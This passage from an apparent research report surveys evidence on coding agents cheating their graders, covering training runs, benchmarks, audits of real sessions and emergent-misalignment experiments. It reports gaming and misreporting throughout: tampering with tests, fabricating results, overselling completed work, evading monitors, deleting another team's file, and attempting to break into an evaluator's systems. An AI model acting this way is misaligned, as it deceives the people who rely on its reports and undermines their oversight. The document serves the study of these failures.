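With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, three small models also began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. But the cheating rate of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero, even with the original examples.

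The models also learned different cheats. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had seen the examples, rewrote the test file in almost every case. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat from RL alone changed the puzzle instead. Given the same numbers and the target of 57, it found an expression that equals 175 and changed the target to 175.

The instructions probably made cheating more likely than it would be in ordinary work, because they told the model that it would get a reward only if the test passed and asked it to return edited versions of both files. They also explained the arithmetic rules, so the intended goal was clear enough. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used the same game with worked examples, 10% of which were cheats. Again, a model trained only on the proxy reward quickly learned to exploit it.

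### Evidence from Qwen's training runs

Alibaba's Qwen team has published some of the best evidence from training on realistic tasks. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on bug repairs taken from public projects. The team had removed each project's later history and its link to the original on GitHub. Later in training, agents began to reconnect the project to GitHub or download it again, which gave them the real fix. The team couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

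The report plots performance on SWE-bench Verified over the course of training, with and without the blocker. As the agent trained without the blocker became more capable, it learned to retrieve the real fix through various git commands, so its rising score doesn't necessarily mean better repairs. With the blocker on, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. After reading attempts by hand, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes similar behavior in a Qwen model trained on tasks with their later history left in. That model tended to earn rewards by looking at future changes to the project.

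By June 2026, the Qwen team had found that removing history and restricting network access were not enough to prevent cheating. For *The Verification Horizon*, the team reviewed attempts by the model Qwen-Turbo on its training tasks and labeled behaviors that could be used to cheat. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving solution material, such as the original patch | 4.32% | 72.34% |
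| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's local history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test setup | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Attempts that retrieved solution material passed 12.35 percentage points more often than average, which suggests that training would tend to reinforce retrieval. For most of the other behaviors, attempts passed less often than average. The team takes this as a sign that its earlier protections had removed much of the advantage those behaviors gave.

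That is reasonable, but the table pools all the tasks together, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Agents may change the test setup mostly when they are stuck on a hard task. If honest attempts at such a task pass 20% of the time and attempts that tamper pass 41% of the time, training still rewards the tampering. Pooling could also exaggerate the benefit of retrieval, if published fixes are easiest to find for easy bugs.

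The labels are broad too. One agent was labeled as changing tests when it created a new file in the test folder to reproduce a bug, after noting that it shouldn't modify the existing tests. Many developers would do the same. The 30% figure for fitting code to visible tests probably also includes some agents that were working out what an unclear instruction meant.

The more convincing evidence comes from comparing two training runs. In one, a monitor checked each attempt for suspicious ways of getting information, such as opening the original patch, and training penalized the attempts it flagged. The other run had no monitor. Averaged over three benchmarks, the final models did as follows:

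| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without being flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scores nearly 8 points higher on the tests, but 20 points lower when only unflagged passes count. Late in training, its unflagged passes dropped sharply while its overall pass rate stayed high, much as true success fell in Countdown-Code.

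The team used the same monitor to shape the training and to measure the result, so the second model may have learned ways of cheating that the monitor misses. They tried to limit this by having another agent look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

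## How often coding models cheat

The Qwen figures describe models still in training. In studies of finished models, measured cheating rates range from 0% to more than 60%. These studies count different things and use tasks of very different difficulty, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was designed.

The first measurements date from 2025. According to Gui, METR reported in June that models had found leaked solutions in a task's metadata and copied answers from the grader. ImpossibleBench, the collection of impossible tasks described above, followed later that year, but it doesn't measure how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating, using problems from an existing programming benchmark and making it easy for agents to hard-code the answers or edit the test files. A model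 judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests added little.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

Most benchmarks of bug repair use bugs that someone has already fixed in public, so an agent that searches for the fix may find it. Gui tested whether models would still search when no fix was available. The 20 tasks came from a private collection and involved three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Gui blocked network access, removed every later version from the projects' histories, and let the agents read files but not change them. Each of nine models attempted every task three times.

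Gui graded the searches by how far they went beyond an engineer's normal work. At the lowest level, an agent looked for later versions on other branches or tried to download the fix. At the next, it searched git's internal storage for old versions that no branch points to. At the highest, it searched the whole disk for another copy of the source code or for the hidden tests. Gui didn't count agents that browsed the history with an ordinary command or that remembered the fix from their training data.

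Nearly every model searched. The clear exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline. Its only flagged search came on a task about a broken build, where looking at the installed packages is part of the job. More models tended to search on harder tasks. No model searched on two of the easier ones, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file type to a description.

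On one of the hard tasks, a timing bug in Linux's network code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognized the setup as a benchmark and reasoned that the real fix might still be somewhere in the project's files. It searched the project's history, then the network, then the disk, before giving up and writing its own plan. On an FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the fix. When that failed, it worked out a repair by reading the code, so it could have done the task without the download.

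On the nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks other than the broken build, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched on eight, Moonshot's general model Kimi K3 on three, and Moonshot's coding version, Kimi K2.7 Code, on none. The difference between the two Moonshot models suggests that specializing in code is not enough to create the habit, although they also differ in age and probably in many other ways.

Gui argues that models learned to search from training environments that leaked the fix. The study has no before-and-after comparison to test this, but Qwen's training runs show how such a habit can form. Some severity labels are debatable. For example, listing the source code installed on the computer counts as critical, though an engineer might do it just to find a missing file. The agents also couldn't edit or build anything, so they had fewer legitimate options when they got stuck. The study did not include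 any GPT or Qwen models.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in another setting. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a check by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The model had access to the web and the project's full history. In 63% of its successful attempts, it had retrieved the known fix, usually by finding the accepted change online and copying it almost word for word.

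The two results are compatible. Gui's agents worked under different instructions, and Jain notes that cheating attempts rose when Cursor told the model to work without stopping. Cursor also counted a milder behavior, looking up a published fix, which o3 did in CAISI's tests.

Cursor then removed the history and restricted web access, and Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tasks where it had retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points. If the whole 14-point drop came from those tasks, the model could have solved about three quarters of them without help. This suggests that models can cheat because answers are easy to find, as well as because tasks are hard. The pass rate of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

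### Passing the visible tests on large projects

Agents can look up a fix only if one already exists. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole programs from written specifications. Its 30 tasks ranged from a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

The agent can run a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. For a database, these cover joining two tables, grouping rows, and filtering the groups. The held-out tests combine the features, for instance in a single query that does all three. The specification tells the agent that the finished program has to handle such combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. The measure is a simple difference:

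gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

With every model, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out tests. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. Letting agents work for longer didn't reliably shrink this gap, and in several settings the gap grew.

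Zhao and colleagues report that the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though their detailed results put the figure at about 27. This is the slope of the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes bad runs rather than typical ones. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

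Some of the gap was plainly due to cheating. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their answers. But the gap also includes ordinary failures, such as features that work separately but don't share data properly, which is more like an oversight than cheating. SpecBench is therefore a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though it is a good measure of how much a passing test suite overstates the quality of a large program.

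### Shortcuts in data and research work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as cleaning data, searching server logs, speeding up code and training a small model. Each job had an honest solution, and the instructions didn't mention monitoring or cheating. Thaman didn't plant any shortcuts, but left the scoring files where agents could read them, as many public benchmarks do. A program flagged cheating from a log of every command and file the agent used. A manual check of 50 flagged runs confirmed 47 of the labels.

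In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a folder meant for the grader, opened a file containing the answers, and copied them in two steps. Another task was a miniature research project in which the agent had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never opened the trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

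These are some of the results, with the share of tasks each model completed correctly in the second column:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The study's closest test of RL's effect on cheating is its comparison of two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero. They share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero with RL. R1-Zero cheated more than 20 times as often as V3, and the difference appeared in all four kinds of task. This is strong evidence that something in the later training affects how often models cheat. It doesn't show that RL caused the difference, because the rest of the later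 training differed too, and it doesn't separate RL on code from RL on other subjects.

For the hard versions, Thaman added data, decoys and tighter limits but left the shortcuts unchanged. An honest solution took a median of 23 steps, up from 12, and the measured cheating rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two models that cheated least, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are too small to be reliable individually. When Thaman chained the steps of a job together, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, so how cheating changes with difficulty is more useful now than the rates.

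### How cheating broke a measure of ability

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model software tasks of many lengths, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model of success is a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability of success is one half. If *H* is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at an 8-hour task.

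A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends on the long ones, and there are few of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate of the horizon then depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

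| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of the three ways of handling cheats is satisfactory. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which was often false for Opus 4.8 in Cursor's check. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving cheats out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR's standard method is to count cheats as failures, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

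This matters for safety because METR was assessing whether the model could fully automate AI research, a capability that would warrant stronger precautions. METR concluded that the model could not, but it had to rely on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI ability.

### Gray Swan's rates for the newest models

The most recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan. The comparison covers 20 models, including the leading ones of late 2026, and gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that companies can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes some of the design and gives further results.

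| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The scenarios take place in 11 simulated work environments and cover more than coding tests. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This fits the definition because the agent freed the space in a way that defeated the purpose of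 the shared storage, though many people would call it recklessness.

Each scenario variant ran five times. If that means 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate comes from a single run and is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The order among the leading models is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between them and Grok 4.7.

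The low rates show that a company can give a model heavy RL on code and still release one that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks. The same models may cheat more on work that is hard for them. In Thaman's tests, two models that never cheated on the standard tasks occasionally cheated on the hard ones. A set of 25 short scenarios may also include few that challenge the best models of late 2026.

A low rate could also mean that a model is better at recognizing tests or hiding its cheating. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan's published figures show no sign that this has happened, but a rate alone can't rule it out.

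### Cheating in real coding sessions

A company can't learn from benchmarks how often its own agents will misbehave. The Transluce study mentioned earlier, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), covers about 8,600 transcripts of real sessions. Some come from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions, and others from Transluce's own staff and systems. Transluce wrote detailed rules for recognizing two kinds of behavior and had a model apply them to each transcript.

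The first is overselling, in which the agent gives a false or overconfident account of its work. One agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to pass, then reported the conversion as complete. The second is monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens checks or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main version without approval. A case was severe if the behavior was blatant and persistent or malicious, or if it had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

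| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A team that ran 10,000 sessions a month at the SWE-chat rates would have about 190 sessions with severe monitor evasion, or six a day, and about 180 with severe overselling. Some sessions may contain both, so the total would be between 190 and 370. Spot checks could easily miss the problem. A manager who read 50 random sessions a month would have a 38% chance of seeing no severe monitor evasion.

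At Transluce's own rates, the same team would have about 10 cases of overselling a month and perhaps no monitor evasion. That difference is the best reason not to apply the 2% figure elsewhere. The sources differ in their users, tasks and models. Zhang warns that even comparisons between models within the data are unreliable, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Permissions probably matter too. An agent can't push unreviewed code into the main version if the system blocks it, so the same model would produce fewer severe cases in a stricter workplace.

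Agents working in teams may cheat more often than agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of one another's submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Showing agents a rejected cheat was also risky, since 34% cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

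Vaid's instructions made cheating more attractive than a normal request would, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work. The spread between agents matters more. The calculation for 10,000 sessions treats each session as independent. If agents share a workspace and copy one another, cases could cluster, with few on most days and very many on a few days.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions they come from, so they can't show how often agents cheat.

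### Whether abler models cheat more

Greater ability could push the rate either way. An abler model can find more ways to cheat, but it also has less need to. The studies disagree about which effect wins:

| Study | What it measured | Abler or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Score lost when published fixes are out of reach | Larger loss in newer Claude models, but not in GPT models |
| Thaman | Shortcuts in data and research tasks | More cheating within OpenAI's models, no pattern across companies |
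| AISI | Rule-breaking in hacking tests | No clear trend |
| Gray Swan | Cheating in simulated office and engineering work | Less cheating in Anthropic's newer Opus model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and held-out tests | Smaller gap |

Jain makes the strongest case that more capable models cheat more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug repairs in several programming languages, Cursor measured how far scores fell when it blocked access to the fixes. At the highest effort setting, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 lost 4.3, and Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost 3.8 and 3.4 points, so the newer model did no worse. Effort also matters separately from ability, since Opus 4.8 lost only 3.8 points at a lower setting.

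The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system while following certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the web for solutions or attacking systems outside the test. Across companies, more capable models didn't try to cheat more often. AISI attributes the differences in cheating rates largely to how companies train their models, including the training meant to make them behave well. Its figures are minimum estimates because the model that checked the transcripts may have missed some cases.

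Studies disagree partly because they count different things. The smaller gaps that Zhao and colleagues found in abler models are hard to interpret, because an abler model writes fewer bugs and would have a smaller gap even if it cheated just as much. Detection methods and test setup can change the numbers even more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passing attempts. An earlier NIST audit found it in 0.3% of all logs from a similar benchmark, Cybench. Kouremetis's figure is about 15% when converted to a share of all attempts, which is still some fifty times higher than NIST's. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

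*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this trouble by planting shortcuts in ordinary command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. No person or model has to judge the transcript, but the benchmark counts only the shortcuts its designers planted.

Task difficulty also explains part of the disagreement. A fixed set of tasks gets easier as models become more capable, so a model that cheats only when it is stuck will cheat less often on those tasks. Its cheating rate could rise again on harder tasks. A fair comparison would give each model tasks that it solves honestly about half the time. None of these studies did this, so a falling cheating rate on a fixed benchmark may reflect greater skill, better behavior or both.

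How companies train their models seems to affect cheating more than the models' ability does. In Thaman's results, the two most successful models, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, completed almost the same share of tasks, but one never cheated on the standard versions and the other did so in nearly 12% of cases. Cheating can also fall quickly between successive models from one company. On Gray Swan's scenarios, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The companies haven't published enough about their training to show which changes were responsible. On current evidence, it isn't generally true that more capable models cheat more.

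More capable models can do more damage when they cheat. During one of its hacking tests, AISI accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to succeed, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. A weaker model might have been just as willing to cheat but unable to try anything so dangerous.

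## Whether cheating learned in code spreads to other behaviour

Nearly all the cheating described so far happened in coding or similar agent work. If training on flawed tests teaches a model only to exploit flawed tests, better tests would remove most of the problem. The consequences are wider if the same training also changes how the model treats customers or supervisors, or how it behaves when nobody is scoring it.

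### Three things a model could learn

Suppose a company trains a model on tasks where ending the program early counts as a pass. The model might learn only this trick and a few others like it. It might instead learn to work out what its grader prefers and do that, a general tendency called reward-seeking. Or it might develop emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior leads to broad bad behavior. It might then give malicious advice or undermine its overseers even when it gains nothing by doing so.

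These outcomes predict different behavior outside code:

| Situation | Coding tricks only | Reward-seeking | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sales agent can meet its quota by recording an invalid sale | No change | Records the sale if it expects the grader to count it | May record the sale |
| A user asks for advice and nobody scores the answer | No change | Hard to predict | Sometimes gives harmful advice |
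| The model believes its grader rewards honesty | No change | Honest | May lie anyway |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The model may pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. A model can hack rewards without being a reward-seeker. For example, one that marks every difficult test as "skip" may have picked up a habit without representing a grader at all. Conversely, a reward-seeker behaves well as long as it believes good behavior earns the reward, so it can do very well on safety tests.

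In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by asserting that humans should be enslaved. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

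### A reproduction with open models

Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments, so they couldn't check whether the result was specific to Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%.

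A solution could cheat the scoring program in three known ways. It could exit early with the success code, return an object that tests as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changes failures to passes. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described these cheats and told the model not to use them. In the other, the team first trained the model on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the cheats, then ran RL without mentioning them in the instructions. As a baseline, the team ran the same RL with the cheats disabled, because RL might change a model's behavior even if the model never cheats.

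All four models learned to cheat in most runs where the instructions described the cheats. After reading the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Broad misalignment was much less consistent. The team measured it with two sets of questions, a test of whether the model disrupts a system that monitors it, and a test of whether it frames a colleague. These are the misalignment rates for some of the worst runs with instructions, and for every document run that learned to cheat:

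| Model and source of the cheats | Betley's questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
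| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misalignment appears in the last two columns. A model with a generally malicious character should also do badly on the questions, but these models mostly didn't. The two Olmo 7B document runs differed only in their random seed, yet one framed a colleague in 65% of attempts and the other in 39%.

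Olmo 32B's overall misalignment after the documents and RL was clearly above its baseline. Olmo 7B had the highest rates of all, but its baseline had also drifted towards misalignment, so its overall increase is less certain, although the rise in framing is clear. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed when it learned the cheats from its instructions, and its overall misalignment fell when the team accidentally combined the documents with the instructions.

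In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, misalignment rose after the models were trained on the documents about cheating, before any RL. Anthropic had reported no such rise. Some of the misalignment that seems to come from learning to cheat may therefore come from the documents.

The choice of judge matters for small models. The original judging rules, written with Claude in mind, counted some gibberish, evasions and misread questions as misaligned. Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a stricter rule that requires clear bad intent. They also dropped two of Anthropic's six tests, including one that most open models couldn't fail because it required them to decode a cipher.

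### What happens with RL alone

Another group of researchers removed both the documents and the hints. In 2026 they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B with RL alone, on a varied set of coding environments that the models could cheat, and left them to discover the cheats. Many cheats depended on the problem, so the models couldn't memorize one trick that always worked.

GPT-OSS and Kimi both learned to cheat. In one environment, GPT-OSS could neither overwrite the tests nor hard-code the expected answers, so it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought before doing so, while Kimi never stated that it was going to cheat.

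The trained models also tried to cheat much more often on some tasks outside the training set, including ImpossibleBench, a chess game against a strong engine, and a collection of exploitable tasks, some of which involved no code. In a task about speeding up a calculation, the researchers expected the model to use more processors than it was allowed. Instead, it did the long calculations before the timer started.

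But the cheating transferred inconsistently. In a maze task, the models could find the file that determined the reward. They rarely looked for it, but exploited it when they did. They tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop, whereas a determined reward-seeker would have kept looking.

Broad misalignment stayed near zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before the training. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models partway through training that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. Cheating dropped briefly and then rose again, and the transcripts contained no mention of the instruction. About 50 training steps later, the models were slightly more likely to cheat on ImpossibleBench but otherwise unchanged.

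*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also found limited transfer. It used four small games, each with a different loophole. A model could behave safely only when the situation looked like a test, copy text to score well on an automatic measure, overstate the correctness of its own answers, or change a score it could access. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models found some of these exploits by chance and repeated them because they were rewarded, while copying text was rewarded from the start. In some cases ordinary performance held steady or improved as models came to rely on the exploit, so a company monitoring only that performance would have missed the problem.

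Models also learned the exploits when they were trained on the answers of a model that already used them. Companies often train new models on older models' output, so an exploit can remain after the environment that produced it is no longer used. In several cases, though, exploits were more persistent in models that had learned them through RL than in models that had copied them.

### Why the results differ

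Some of the difference may come from the models themselves. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude might associate cheating with immorality more strongly than open models do, or have a firmer sense of itself, so that doing bad things in training leads it to act as a bad model in general. But Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B did become broadly misaligned when the RL-only researchers trained them to imitate insecure code, so these models can acquire emergent misalignment even if RL is a less effective way to produce it in them.

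How a model finds out about the cheats seems more important. Documents about reward hacking may teach it that cheating counts as misconduct, so that learning to cheat also teaches it to be a model that misbehaves. An instruction not to cheat could have a similar effect, because each successful cheat then also disobeys the instruction. The RL-only models had neither the documents nor the instruction for most of their training. This would explain why misalignment was strong in Anthropic's experiment, uneven in AISI's and nearly absent with RL alone. It also fits Anthropic's success with inoculation prompting (telling a model during training that a shortcut is allowed), although AISI's attempt to reproduce that gave no clear result.

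The late instruction that cheating was evil didn't produce misalignment, as it should have if this explanation were right. This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation, because the models were already in the habit of cheating and may have learned to ignore the instruction.

The variety of cheats could also affect how much misalignment develops. Golechha and colleagues expect a wider range to cause more, because a model that can't just memorize three tricks has to learn something more general. The RL-only experiment had a much wider range and produced less misalignment, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

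Training settings could also hide the effect. Some AISI runs penalized the model for drifting far from its starting point. With a larger penalty, Olmo often worked towards an honest solution in its chain of thought but then submitted a cheat. Measured misalignment was lower in these runs, either because the model had learned less from cheating or because bad intentions were harder to find in its reasoning. The RL-only researchers used no such penalty, so it can't explain their result, but they acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a different one.

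On balance, cheating in code can cause emergent misalignment under some conditions, but not reliably. Earlier training on text about cheating is probably one of those conditions. The RL-only result is therefore less reassuring for future models than it looks, because text about reward hacking is now common on the internet and some of it will end up in their pretraining data.

### Reasoning about the grader

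Some of the evidence for reward-seeking comes from what models write in their chain of thought. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. In one test, the model plays an agent that has to log readings above a permitted limit. A metagaming model considers how an evaluator might score the log, although the scenario doesn't mention one.

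OpenAI followed this reasoning through part of the RL that produced o3, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this RL included no alignment environments. The model never wrote this in ability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. In the logging scenario, metagaming increased while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for a file that might contain the grader.

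Metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and it occurred alongside both good and bad behavior. OpenAI found no sign of the malicious character associated with emergent misalignment, including on two of the tests from Anthropic's experiment. However, successful reward hacking was rare during this part of the training, so the run provides little evidence about how frequent cheating affects a model.

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of attempts to 58.3% in the released o3. In the logging scenario, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model began to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing about its grader. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex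 conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, though the two rates aren't comparable.

A model's written reasoning is a poor measure of how much its grader influences it. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to tempt them, two o3 checkpoints (versions saved during training) wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model had written nothing about it.

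### A measure of reward-seeking

Models sometimes plainly satisfy a grader instead of the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number. Stray data next to the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A capable model may side with the user because it recognizes such a setup as a test. OpenAI and the research group Apollo therefore built a measure that changes the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as company memos and textbooks, that teach each copy an opposite belief about what the grader prefers. The documents describe only the grader's preferences and not how AI models respond to them, so neither copy can learn the behavior by imitation.

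Changing the belief about the grader isn't enough on its own. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to help them. So the documents also teach that someone else, such as the user or the developer, wants the opposite. If *f* is a feature of the code, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing party, the score is:

grader gap = rate of *f* when *G* prefers *f* and *D* opposes it − rate of *f* when *G* opposes *f* and *D* prefers it

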